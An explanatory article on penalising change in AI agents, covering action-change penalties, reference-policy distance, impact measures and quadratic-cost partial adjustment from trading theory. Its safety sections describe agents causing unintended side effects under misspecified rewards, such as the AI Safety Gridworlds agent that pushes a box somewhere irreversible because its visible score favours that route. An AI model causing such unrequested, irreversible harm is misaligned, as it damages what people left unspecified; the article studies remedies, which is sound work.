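# Penalising change in AI agents: action-change costs and impact measures for gradual adjustment

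## What a penalty on change is and what it is for

A penalty on change is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score the more it changes something, whether its own last action, its general way of acting or the world around it. The term penalises large, sudden moves heavily, so an agent that maximises the whole objective will often approach its goal in steps. Engineers use such penalties to stop robots from shaking and heating systems from switching on and off all day. Traders have a similar problem, because every trade costs money. AI safety researchers have a more ambitious aim, to keep a capable agent from changing parts of the world that nobody asked it to touch.

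### The agent and its objective

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop, in which an agent observes its environment, picks an action using its policy, and receives a new observation from the environment. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the state is the situation at that moment. The reward is a number that scores the action.

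For example, suppose an agent controls one valve in a heating system and sets it every minute to a number between 0 and 100. The state is the current setting and the temperature, and the action is the next setting. The valve is at 40, and today's best setting, the target, is 50. The reward each minute is minus the square of the distance between the new setting and the target, so it is 0 at 50, −25 at 45 and −100 at 40.

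The agent maximises its return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the Q-value as the agent's expected return if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on.

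Suppose γ is 0.9 and the policy always goes straight to the target. Jumping to 50 now has a Q-value of 0, and stopping at 45 on the way has a Q-value of −25, so the agent jumps. If each move also carries a penalty equal to the square of its size, the jump's Q-value drops to −100. The half-step loses 25 for being off target and 25 for the move, and the remaining half-step a minute later loses another 25, discounted to 22.5. The gradual route therefore has a Q-value of −72.5, so the agent chooses it.

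Nearly all the penalties in this field have the same shape:

reward − λ × (measure of change)

The penalty weight λ sets how heavily change counts relative to reward. In the sum above it was 1. At 0.1 the total would be 10 for the jump and 29.75 for the two half-steps, so the agent would jump again. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey, 2026) writes the penalty as λ‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖², where the squared term is the difference between the present action and the previous one. It also includes recent actions in the agent's state, because an agent that cannot observe its last action cannot work out the penalty for its next one. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses a penalty of the same form, but there λ multiplies the gap between the present state of the world and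 a baseline state.

### A price or a limit

A designer can also forbid change beyond some level instead of penalising it. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard version, in which the agent maximises expected return while keeping expected total cost at or below a threshold. The two approaches are mathematically close because, under certain conditions, penalising the cost in the reward with the right weight λ gives the same solution as the constraint. Many training algorithms search for this λ by raising it while the cost exceeds the threshold and lowering it when the cost is below. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the "price" of breaking the limit.

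A penalty guarantees less than a limit does, though. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off but doesn't fix the resulting level of the penalised quantity. A technician can't tell from λ = 1 how fast the valve will move, because that also depends on the units of the reward and how much reward is at stake. If the target is 90 instead of 50, the same agent with the same λ takes much bigger steps, whereas a cap of 2 points a minute limits its speed to that rate wherever the target is.

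Ramirez and colleagues also give a small problem in which no penalty coefficient works. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x no higher than some level ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε. With any coefficient below 1, the penalised solution is π/2, which breaks the limit. With any coefficient above 1, it is 0, which keeps sin x further below the limit than necessary and makes cos x as large as possible. They also object that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering a coefficient looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone who relaxes a limit has to do so openly.

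A penalty may suit a soft preference better than a limit does. Much of what people want from a valve is soft. For example, nobody minds whether it travels 300 or 310 points in a day. But a limit is needed to prevent pressure that would break the pipes.

A limit on change must also specify the period it covers. A cap of 2 points a minute *on average* over five minutes permits a jump of 10 followed by four idle minutes. Averages across runs have a similar problem. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that a policy can satisfy an aggregate cost constraint while individual runs violate the underlying condition. The remedy is a constraint that must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's torque, which needs such a constraint because exceeding the maximum even once can ruin the hardware.

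### What the agent pays for

The simplest method penalises the difference between each action and the one just before it, ignoring earlier actions. This is the action-change penalty of the valve example, and according to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) it is the prevailing approach for four-legged and humanoid robots that learn in simulation before they run on hardware.

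A designer can instead penalise the distance between the agent's whole policy and an earlier or trusted policy, called the reference policy. Suppose a technician's rule sets the valve to 60 on cold days and 40 on mild ones. A new policy that picks 62 and 41 is close to that rule, while one that picks 90 and 5 is far from it. Because a policy usually gives each possible action a probability, designers usually use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) note in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* that two widely used training algorithms, TRPO and PPO, include a measure of policy divergence.

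Closeness to a reference policy and smoothness over time are easy to confuse, but an agent can have one without the other. Suppose the weather flips between cold and mild every few minutes, so the technician's rule moves the valve by 20 each time. An agent that copies the rule exactly incurs no penalty for distance from the reference, but it incurs an action-change penalty with every move. An agent that keeps the valve at 90 in all weather incurs no action-change penalty after the first move, even though its policy is far from the technician's.

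The remaining option is to penalise effects on the world. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call an action low-impact if it made little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. To apply that definition, an agent needs a baseline, a measure of the difference and a model that predicts its action's effects. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the baseline in the side-effects literature is often a scenario in which the agent takes no action. Naiff and Goel also consider using the state of the world when the agent started as a baseline.

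An impact measure for the valve would count changes in temperature and pressure but not in the dial setting. The penalty then depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a cold front arrives and the agent opens the valve to hold the room at 20 degrees. The penalty is zero if the baseline is the initial state, because the room is still at 20, but large if the baseline is inaction, because the room would otherwise have cooled to 12.

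### Speed, distance and side effects

People who ask for a gradual agent may want to limit its speed (how much can change in one period), its total distance (how far it can ever get from where it started), or its side effects (changes in the world that the task did not require). Suppose the building's owner wants all three limits, so that the valve moves no more than 2 points a minute, stays within 10 points of its starting position of 40, and does no harm to the rest of the building.

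| What the agent does | Speed | Total distance | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the valve by 1 point a minute for an hour, up to 100, and overheats the rooms | kept | broken | broken |
| Jumps from 40 to 50 at once, and the pressure surge cracks an old joint | broken | kept | broken |
| Swings from 40 to 100 at once while the pipe is shut off, so that no temperature or pressure changes | broken | broken | kept |

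A speed limit by itself only buys time. At 2 points a minute the valve can cross its entire range in 50 minutes.

An agent can stay within limits on both speed and distance and still do lasting damage, as a test environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) shows. The agent moves across a grid one cell at a time, earning 50 points for reaching a goal and losing 1 point per step. A box blocks its way. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box down to a spot from which it cannot move it back. On the longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can still move it back. A separate score, which the agent does not see, reflects what the designers want and subtracts a further 5 or 10 points for leaving the box stuck. The agent moves at the same speed on both routes and ends at the same goal, so a limit on speed or distance cannot separate them. The 1-point penalty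 per step, in effect a small penalty on distance travelled, gives the harmful route a higher visible score.

### Why people want gradual change

One reason to penalise change is to reduce wear on equipment. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, note that frequent adjustment wears out valves and dampers faster. They trained a controller for a simulated seven-zone office, where it chose one of four fan settings for each zone every five minutes. A penalty proportional to the change in each setting cut their measure of fluctuation by 69%, from 6.86 to 2.13. Energy use stayed at about 138 kWh, and the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants rose only slightly, from 7.08% to 7.16%. The penalty's side effects depend heavily on the controller, and they were larger with the others tested. With DreamerV3, a well-known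 learning method, energy use rose from 149 to 155 kWh and predicted dissatisfaction from 9.9% to 12.8%. The experiment measured switching rather than valve wear, so longer equipment life is a reasonable inference.

Robots show the same trade-off. Mysore and colleagues cut a drone's power consumption by almost 80% with a smoother controller; a jumpy one could overheat the motors. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), removing the smoothness penalties from a humanoid controller's reward helped the robot track its target motions better, but raised the rate of change of its actions from 0.54 to 1.46.

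Trading costs money, and too much of it can turn a profitable strategy into a losing one, according to *Optimal Trading with Linear and (small) Non-Linear Costs* (2015), partly because each purchase pushes the price up against the buyer. In *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (2013), Gârleanu and Pedersen showed that the best strategy in their model is to trade part of the way towards an aim, which is a weighted average of the present target and the targets expected later. For trading, and to some extent for wear, λ stands for a real expense that someone can estimate, whereas the other motives for gradual change provide no such figure.

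One benefit of gradual change is that it leaves time to notice mistakes. Central banks, for example, have typically moved interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point at a time, according to Treasury & Risk's *Fed embraces gradualism a familiar policy for uncertain times* (2024). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech that caution lets officials gather data and update their forecasts before they go further, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Calls for Caution Toward Additional Rate Cuts* (2025). But gradual change can also be too slow, and the Fed cut rates rapidly to zero when the financial crisis struck and again when the pandemic did.

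Economists often trace the case for caution to a 1967 paper by William Brainard, which policymakers still invoke, as Basis Point Insight's *Hasn't Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* (2026) recounts. The principle is to avoid aggressive action when its effects are uncertain. That is an argument for a smaller response, while Barr's is for a slower one, and the two call for different penalties. A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, so a hard cap on speed is the natural way to give a technician five minutes to intervene before the valve reaches 50, provided the technician is watching.

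In AI safety, the main reason to penalise change is doubt about whether the stated goal is right. Leike and colleagues use the example of a robot told to move a box. Its objective doesn't cover the vase in its path, so it receives no penalty for breaking the vase, and a designer cannot list every such object in advance. Lindner and colleagues argue that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so penalising large changes is a rough substitute for everything the designer forgot to specify. Naiff and Goel hope that low impact will be an easier objective to give an agent than the full range of human values. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and do nothing else, and they address the difficulty of that last requirement.

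A penalty on the size of a change is still a rough substitute, because it does not distinguish damage from changes beyond the task that are harmless or even welcome. Inaction is also not always a safe standard. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. In the valve example, an agent that leaves a closed valve closed on a freezing night may cause the pipes to burst.

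## How a quadratic cost of change produces gradual adjustment

In the valve example, the loss and the penalty on moves are both quadratic, so the agent's best policy is to close a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in every period. This fraction, the adjustment rate k, depends on how far ahead the agent looks. The simplest agent considers only the present period.

### The one-period rule

The valve stands at x₀ and the target is T. The agent picks the new setting x that minimises

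(q/2)(x − T)² + (λ/2)(x − x₀)²

Here q is the off-target cost, which sets how fast the loss grows as the valve sits further from its target, and λ is the penalty weight. The halves only tidy the algebra. A small step towards the target lowers the first term at the rate q(T − x) and raises the second at the rate λ(x − x₀). The agent stops where the two rates are equal:

x = x₀ + [q/(q + λ)](T − x₀)

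The agent closes a fraction q/(q + λ) of the gap. With q = 0.5 and λ = 2, that fraction is one fifth, so a valve at 40 with a target of 50 moves to 42.

Because both penalties are squared, the agent always moves toward the target, but only part of the way. The first point of movement, from 40 to 41, adds 1 to the penalty for change and takes 4.75 off the penalty for being away from the target. If the valve went the whole distance in one move, the last point, from 49 to 50, would add 19 and take off 0.25. The agent also closes the same fraction of every gap, one fifth, so a valve 50 points from its target moves 10 points and a valve 1 point away moves a fifth of a point.

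### The model with many periods

Gârleanu and Pedersen solved the same problem for an investor who trades in every period and cares about all of them. With a single security, the investor chooses holdings x_t to maximise the expected sum over all periods of

(1 − ρ)^(t+1) [x_t r_(t+1) − (γ/2)σ²x_t²] − (1 − ρ)^t (λσ²/2)(x_t − x_(t−1))²

The first term in the bracket is profit, which is the holding multiplied by the security's return above the risk-free rate. The second is a penalty for risk, where σ² is the variance of the return and γ is the investor's risk aversion (the previous section used γ for the discount factor). The last term is the cost of trading, which is quadratic because a purchase raises the price in proportion to its size and the investor pays the higher price on every unit. The discount rate is ρ, so each period of delay multiplies a payoff by 1 − ρ.

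This objective can be rewritten in the same form as the valve's. If the expected return is μ, the bracket is on average μx − (γσ²/2)x², which equals a constant minus (γσ²/2)(x − μ/(γσ²))². The investor therefore has a target, μ/(γσ²), and a loss proportional to the square of the distance from it. This target is the Markowitz portfolio, the best holding when trading is free. Risk aversion, γ, plays the role of the off-target cost, and both equal q when σ² = 1.

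Dynamic programming solves this problem by splitting it into one decision now and a single number that summarises everything later. The value function gives that number for each starting position, and the Bellman equation links its values in successive periods. The value of starting a period is the highest achievable total of the discounted payoff from the new position, plus the discounted value of starting the next period there, minus the penalty for moving now.

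Take a fixed target, and let g be the gap before the move and h the gap after it. Guess that the value of starting with gap g is −(a/2)g², for some number a still to be found. The Bellman equation becomes

−(a/2)g² = max over h of { −(λ/2)(g − h)² − (1 − ρ)(q/2)h² − (1 − ρ)(a/2)h² }

This is the one-period problem again, with (1 − ρ)(q + a) in the place of q. The agent therefore closes the fraction

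k = (1 − ρ)(q + a) / [(1 − ρ)(q + a) + λ]

A second relation pins down a. Starting slightly closer to the target saves a·g per unit of distance, according to the value function. At the best policy it also saves exactly what the agent would have paid for the last bit of its move, which is λ(g − h), or λkg. Hence a = λk. Together the two relations give a quadratic equation,

a² + [q + λρ/(1 − ρ)]a − λq = 0

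and its positive root is the closed form that Gârleanu and Pedersen report:

a = { −[q(1 − ρ) + λρ] + √([q(1 − ρ) + λρ]² + 4qλ(1 − ρ)²) } / [2(1 − ρ)]

The guess succeeds because the best achievable value of a quadratic expression is itself quadratic, so the value function keeps its shape from one period to the next. The same holds when the target moves. Let f_t stand for the signals from which the investor forecasts returns. The value function is then −½A_xx x² + A_xf x f + ½A_ff f² + A_0, where the A's are constants. Random shocks to the signals affect only A_0. They change how much the investor can expect to earn but not what to do. The policy is

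x_t = x_(t−1) + k(aim_t − x_(t−1)), with k = a/λ

The aim averages present and expected targets, so if the target is fixed, the aim is the target.

### Why looking ahead speeds the agent up

Gârleanu and Pedersen illustrate their model with q = 0.5, λ = 2 and ρ = 0.05. These values give a ≈ 0.742 and k ≈ 0.371, compared with 0.2 for the one-period rule. A valve that starts 10 points below a fixed target moves 3.7 points in the first period, and its total movement reaches 6.0, 7.5, 8.4 and 9.0 points over the next four. The table compares this path with two others and gives the total discounted cost of each over an infinite horizon.

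| Policy | First five settings, from 40 towards 50 | Cost of moving | Cost of being off target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-period rule, k = 0.2 | 42.0, 43.6, 44.9, 45.9, 46.7 | 10.2 | 38.8 | 49.0 |
| Many-period rule, k = 0.371 | 43.7, 46.0, 47.5, 48.4, 49.0 | 22.1 | 15.0 | 37.1 |
| Jump, k = 1 | 50 throughout | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The many-period agent incurs twice the movement cost of the one-period agent, but staying closer to its target reduces its loss by more than the extra cost. Closing a point of the gap now lowers the loss in this period and every later one, and leaves less distance for later moves to cover. The one-period agent counts only the reduction in this period's loss, so it prefers a move to 42, with a loss of 20, to a move to 43.7, with a loss of 23.7. The many-period agent behaves as if the weight on being off target were (1 − ρ)(q + a), or 1.18, instead of 0.5.

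A designer can correct a short-sighted agent's speed of adjustment by lowering the penalty on change. With λ = 0.85 instead of 2, the one-period rule also closes 37.1% of the gap. This correction works for a fixed target, but not in general for a moving one.

Looking ahead makes the agent adjust faster only if it gives the future enough weight. The penalty for moving applies immediately, while the penalty for being off target applies one period later, so heavy discounting favours staying put. At ρ = 0.5 the adjustment rate falls to 0.175, slightly below the one-period figure.

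The many-period agent is also less sensitive to the penalty weight. If λ rises tenfold, from 2 to 20, the one-period rate drops from 0.2 to 0.024, but the many-period rate drops only from 0.371 to 0.124. A higher penalty slows the agent, but it also makes each point of progress more valuable to keep. The pattern is clearest in continuous time, where the agent adjusts at every instant. Gârleanu and Pedersen (2016), in *Dynamic portfolio choice with frictions*, showed that the continuous solution is the limit of the period-by-period ones. Collin-Dufresne, Daniel and Sağlam (2024), in *Optimal Dynamic Asset Allocation with Transaction Costs*, give the speed of adjustment as ½[√(ρ² + 4q/λ) − ρ]. Without discounting this is √(q/λ), the rate that Smerlak (2026) derived from signal filtering theory in *Optimal Trading Filters and the Value of Predictive Signals*. A designer therefore has to raise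 λ about fourfold to halve the speed. Doubling both q and λ leaves the speed unchanged, because only their ratio matters.

### Aiming in front of the target

A target that is about to move back is worth less of a journey than one that will stay. The investor's targets do tend to move back, because the signals that predict returns fade. The aim therefore gives some weight to later targets:

aim_t = z · target_t + (1 − z) · (expected aim_(t+1)), with z = q/(q + a)

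With the same parameters, z is about 0.40. Today's target gets 40% of the weight, the next period's expected target 24%, the one after that 14%, and so on. A higher penalty weight lowers z, because when an agent moves slowly, today's decision still affects its position many periods later. Gârleanu and Pedersen call this weighting of future targets "aiming in front of the target", and compare it to a hunter aiming ahead of a flying duck.

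If a signal fades by a fraction φ each period, the average has a simple form. The agent multiplies that signal's contribution to the target by

1/(1 + φa/q)

In the illustration, the slow signal fades at a rate of 0.1 per period and the fast one at 0.4. The formula scales the slow signal by about 0.87 and the fast one by about 0.63. At λ = 20 the factors would be 0.67 and 0.34, so the ratio of the slow signal's weight to the fast one's would be about twice what it is when change carries no penalty.

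For the valve, suppose that a draught lifts the best setting from 40 to 50 and that the effect fades by 40% a minute. If nothing else happens, the agent does this:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50.0 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 42.2 | 41.3 |
| Aim | 46.3 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 40.8 |
| Valve | 42.3 | 42.9 | 42.6 | 42.2 | 41.7 |

The agent already turns the valve down in the third minute, although the valve is still below the target. By the fifth minute the valve is above the target, because moving it back also costs money. If the draught had been permanent, the agent's first step would have moved the valve to 43.7 instead of 42.3.

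An agent that follows this rule does not need to store its history, because its present position is a weighted average of all its past aims. The weights are multiplied by 1 − k for each period further back: 37%, 23%, 15% and so on. Smerlak describes the same rule as an exponential moving average of the signal.

The one-period rule cannot reproduce this behaviour when there are several signals, because it moves towards the present target and so treats a signal that will vanish tomorrow like one that will last a year. A designer can tune q and λ to correct the rule's overall speed and scale, but Gârleanu and Pedersen point out that no choice of the two numbers makes it give more weight to signals that fade more slowly. That would require changing the forecasts.

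### The test on commodity futures

Gârleanu and Pedersen tested the rule on 15 commodity futures, including crude oil, gold, copper, coffee and sugar, using daily prices from January 1996 to January 2009. They predicted each day's price change from the average change over the past five days, one year and five years, each divided by its standard deviation. Prices tended to continue their moves of the past week and year, and to reverse those of the past five years. The five-day signal lost half its strength in 2.4 days, the one-year signal in 206 days and the five-year signal in 700 days.

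The trading cost is an estimate from earlier research on stocks, in which an order for 1.59% of a day's volume moves the price by about 0.1%. Together with the paper's figure for risk aversion, this makes λ 500 times as large as q. The formulas above then give an adjustment rate of about 4.4% a day. They scale the one-year signal by 0.93 and the five-year signal by 0.98, but the five-day signal by only 0.15, which accounts for most of the difference between the strategies.

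The comparison uses the Sharpe ratio, which is return per unit of risk. One competing strategy ignored costs and moved all the way to the target every day. Ten others moved a fixed fraction of the way towards the current target each day, from 1% to 10%. These rates gave the one-period approach an advantage, because its own formula would have set the rate at 0.2%, far below the best rates in the test.

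| Strategy | Sharpe ratio before costs | After costs | After costs, if trading costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump to the target | 0.83 | −9.84 | −10.11 |
| Best one-period rule | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Many-period rule | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The one-period rule's figure before costs is for a speed of 3% a day; a speed of 2% a day did equally well after costs. Faster versions did worse, and at 8% a day or more the strategy lost money. No speed worked well for the one-period rules, because at high speeds they incurred trading costs chasing the five-day signal, and at low speeds they missed much of the gain available from the slower signals. The many-period rule could move fairly fast because it largely ignored the five-day signal. Its advantage grew from about a quarter to about a third when trading became more expensive.

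These results overstate what an investor could have earned. Gârleanu and Pedersen fitted the return forecasts on the same 13 years in which they tested the strategies, so the strategies traded on relationships that nobody could have known at the time. They did this to isolate the effect of the trading rule from the noise of real forecasting. All the strategies used the same forecasts, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their individual performance figures. But hindsight still gives the many-period rule some advantage, because only that rule uses the decay rates, which were also estimated from the full sample. Gârleanu and Pedersen also note that the five-day effect is fragile and changes sign in some versions of the regression.

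### What the simple rule assumes

The agent closes a constant fraction of the gap only when the loss and the penalty for moving are both quadratic. The marginal gain from moving and the marginal penalty are then both linear, so they are equal at a point that divides every gap in the same proportion. With penalties of other shapes, the fraction is no longer constant, and some of them make the agent wait for a while before it moves.

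The dynamics must also be linear, which here means that the agent's position changes by exactly the amount it chooses, signals fade by a constant proportion, and there are no limits on where the agent may go. The lack of limits doesn't matter for the valve if all the targets lie between 0 and 100. Each aim is an average of targets and each position is an average of aims, so the valve stays in that range too.

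A single rate k is enough only if the cost of moving is proportional to the risk of holding. Otherwise, an investor with many securities needs a matrix of rates, as would an agent that sets many valves whose effects interact. The cost must also fall entirely at the time of the change. When trades have lasting effects on prices, the rule needs more memory, and Smerlak shows that for one plausible pattern of slow decay, no finite set of stored numbers reproduces it exactly.

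The assumption that is hardest to meet in practice is that the agent knows q, λ and the decay of its signals, and that these stay constant. For an investor, q contains the variance of returns, which rises and falls. Chan, Sircar and Zimbidis (2025), in *Optimal Trading under Instantaneous and Persistent Price Impact*, let the variance change and found that the equation for the value function became non-linear, so they could only approximate the solution by adding corrections to the constant-variance rule. In two-year simulations with slowly changing variance, these corrections raised the average result by 0.34 percentage points when the variance began at 0.1, half its long-run level, and by less than 0.01 percentage points when it began at 0.6.

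A wrong estimate of decay can do more harm than not looking ahead. Suppose the valve's target has moved permanently from 40 to 50, but the agent keeps assuming that the shift will fade by 40% a minute. It always aims at 46.3, so it stays at least 3.7 points from the target. Its total cost is about 98, twice that of the one-period rule and nearly as high as that of the jump.

*Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) proves that, in general, planning with a richer model never lowers the expected result if the model is correct, since the simpler policy is still available. Planning with an estimated model can lower it. By the paper's test, an estimated improvement is safe to act on only if it exceeds twice the largest error that the estimated scores of the two policies could contain. In the fixed-target example, the many-period rule beats the one-period rule by 11.9. If each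 total could be wrong by up to 5, the true gain is still at least 1.9, but if each could be wrong by up to 6, the many-period rule might be worse.

When there is no formula for the policy, a computer can often find it. Ma and Smith (2025), in *On the Effect of Alpha Decay and Transaction Costs*, study an investor for whom both past and present values of a signal predict returns. They compute the policy by value iteration, which applies a Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle, and prove that their version converges.

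Reinforcement learning does not need a model of the market. Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization*, trained an agent in simulated markets where the best or nearly best strategy was already known. The agent recovered the main features of that strategy and earned close to the best reward. Brini and Tantari (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Trading with Predictable Returns*, used the quadratic-cost model itself. Their agents observed only the latest return and their own holding, and chose how much to trade. They could match the closed-form rule when its assumptions held, and outperform it when the simulation included extreme shocks and bursts of volatility. The agents had some help, because Brini and Tantari based the range of permitted trades on the size of the formula's trades. Still, an agent can evidently learn gradual adjustment from the charge,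 without having it programmed in.

### Other preferences

The investor in the model dislikes variance within each period but is indifferent to the risk that future opportunities will change. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues show that such an investor trades exactly as if the path of expected returns were certain. They then consider an investor who cares instead about the risk to wealth over a long horizon. This investor still moves part of the way towards an aim, but the aim and the speed now depend on how price shocks are related to changes in expected returns. If prices tend to fall when expected returns rise, the security is less risky in the long run than it looks day to day. The investor then aims for a larger holding and approaches it more slowly.

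They estimated the benefit for the 25 largest US stocks between 2014 and 2019, using the daily balance of retail buying and selling as the signal. Taking long-run risk into account raised the investor's certainty-equivalent wealth, the guaranteed sum the investor would consider as good as the gamble, by up to 7% over horizons of three to six months.

Other work on preferences reaches similar results. Ma, Siu and Zhu (2019), in *Dynamic portfolio choice with return predictability and transaction costs*, consider an investor who cares only about wealth on a final date. The volatility of the signals now affects the strategy, and the aim converges to the frictionless target as the date approaches, because there is less future to prepare for. Shi (2025), in *Dynamic Portfolio Choice with Intertemporal Hedging and Transaction Costs*, again finds a constant speed, but it depends on the risk of holding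 a position that is expensive to exit.

Partial adjustment is therefore more robust to a change of preferences than the formula for k. The original formula applies to most AI agents, provided its other assumptions hold. A standard reinforcement-learning agent's objective does not depend on how much its total reward varies, so the corrections for long-run risk arise only if a designer makes the agent averse to that variation.

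## Choosing the form of the penalty

The quadratic penalty makes an agent move in steps because each extra point of movement adds more to the penalty than the one before. A designer could instead penalise every point equally, apply a fixed penalty to every move whatever its size, or cap the size of each move and apply no penalty. Of these, only the cap produces gradual movement. The other two make the agent jump or stay where it is.

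### Four forms on one task

The valve again starts at 40 with a fixed target of 50. The discount rate ρ is still 0.05 and the off-target cost q is 0.5, so a gap of g points adds 0.25g² to the loss each minute. The current minute's loss counts in full here, whereas Gârleanu and Pedersen discount it once. Counting it in full raises the quadratic rule's adjustment rate from 0.371 to 0.379 at λ = 2.

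If a charge of 20 per point replaces the quadratic penalty, the valve goes straight to 48 and stays there. Postponing a one-point move by a minute saves 5% of its charge, which is 1, but leaves the valve a point further from its target for that minute, which costs about 0.5 times the gap. While the gap is above 2, waiting costs more than it saves, so the agent should move at once. Below that, waiting always saves more than it costs, so the agent never closes the rest of the gap.

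A fixed penalty of 45 per move leads to a similar calculation. Postponing the move reduces the penalty by 2.25 but adds 0.25g² for leaving a gap of g, and the two are equal when g is 3. The agent therefore ignores gaps smaller than 3. When it moves, it closes the whole gap, because the penalty is the same however long the move is.

A cap of 2 points a minute does not penalise movement up to that rate, so the agent has no reason to go slower and takes five equal steps.

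| Form | Minute 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total off-target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, λ = 2 | 43.8 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 15.2 |
| Proportional, 20 per point | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 20.0 |
| Fixed, 45 per move | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Cap of 2 points | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 29.0 |

The strengths of the four penalties are arbitrary, so the shapes of the paths matter more than the losses. Changing the strength of the proportional or fixed penalty does not make the valve move gradually. With a proportional penalty of 50 per point, the valve jumps to 45 and stops, and at 100 per point it never leaves 40. A fixed penalty above 500 keeps it at 40, and any smaller one moves it straight to 50.

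Mei, DeMiguel and Nogales (2016), in *Multiperiod portfolio optimization with multiple risky assets and general transaction costs*, proved the same contrast for investors with many assets and fixed targets. With a proportional charge, the investor trades in the first period or not at all. If the charge grows as the trade's size raised to a power above 1 and up to 2, the investor trades in every period, because several small trades cost less than one large one, and never quite reaches the target. In their numerical examples, the investor approached the target more slowly as the power rose. Research on large trades suggests that real costs follow a power between 1 and 2.

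Unlike the quadratic penalty, the cap limits the valve's speed however far away the target is. But the cap has no effect when the gap is small, so a valve with only a cap follows every movement of a target that jitters by a point or two. A designer can combine the cap with the quadratic penalty, in which case the valve goes to 42, 44, 46, 47.5 and 48.5. The cap determines the early steps, and the penalty determines the later ones, once the rule would choose a step of less than 2.

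### Short-sighted agents may never move

Proportional and fixed charges are much more sensitive than the quadratic penalty to how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that counts only the present minute gains at most 5 from the first point of movement, which is less than the charge of 20, so it does not move. It would move only if the gap exceeded 40, compared with 2 for an agent that looks ahead indefinitely. Under the quadratic penalty, the short-sighted agent still moves, but at about half the speed.

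Mei and colleagues measured this effect with data on 15 commodity futures. Their investor started with equal amounts in each, paid 0.5% on every trade and had a horizon of 22 trading days. An investor who considered one day at a time never traded, because they compared the one-off cost of a trade with a single day's benefit. This lost 60% of the achievable utility, while ignoring trading costs altogether lost 49%.

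The discount rate matters for the same reason. With a fixed target, the agent tolerates a gap of cρ/q, where c is the charge per point. If an engineer changes the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.90, perhaps to make training easier, the gap doubles from 2 points to 4. If the task ends at a known time, the agent also tolerates a larger gap as the end approaches, and with ten minutes left it would stop about 5 points short.

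### The no-trade band

In economics, the no-trade region, or no-trade band, is the range of positions in which an investor should leave a portfolio alone. If the target moves and the position reaches the edge of this range, the form of the charge determines what happens next.

*Portfolio Selection with Transaction Costs* (Davis and Norman, 1990) solved the problem for an investor who has a bank account and one stock and pays a fixed percentage on every transaction. On a graph of the bank balance against the value of the stock, the no-trade region is a wedge. When the investor's holdings reach the edge of the wedge, the investor trades just enough to stay inside it.

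Even a small charge creates a wide band. *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs* (Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner, 2016) explains this by adding two losses. If the target wanders randomly and the band has width Δ, the average loss from being off target grows with Δ². When the charge is proportional to the size of the trade, at rate c, the cost of the trading needed to stay inside the band is proportional to c/Δ. The sum is smallest when Δ is proportional to the cube root of c. When the charge is a fixed amount per trade, the investor trades all the way back to the target, and the next trade comes after a time proportional to Δ². The trading cost is then proportional to the charge divided by Δ², so the best width grows with the fourth root of the charge. A designer who wants to halve the band must therefore cut a proportional charge to an eighth, or a fixed charge to a sixteenth.

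By their formula for the proportional case, an investor with a relative risk aversion of 3 who would ideally keep half of their wealth in stocks should let that share drift between about 43% and 57% if trades cost 1%. At a cost of 0.1%, the band still runs from 47% to 53%. Lo, Mamaysky and Wang (2004), in *Asset prices and trading volume under fixed transactions costs*, likewise found that small fixed costs can produce large no-trade regions.

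A wide band may do little harm. Constantinides found in *Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs* (1986) that investors can cope with even large costs by trading much less, at little loss to themselves. *Portfolio Choice with Transaction Costs* (2012) explains that this is because small deviations from the best position cause very little loss. For the investor who pays 1%, the formula gives a total loss of about 0.016 percentage points of return a year if stock prices have an annual volatility of 15%. But that calculation assumes that the best share of stocks never changes. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues found much larger losses when expected returns vary, because the investor then misses opportunities by not trading.

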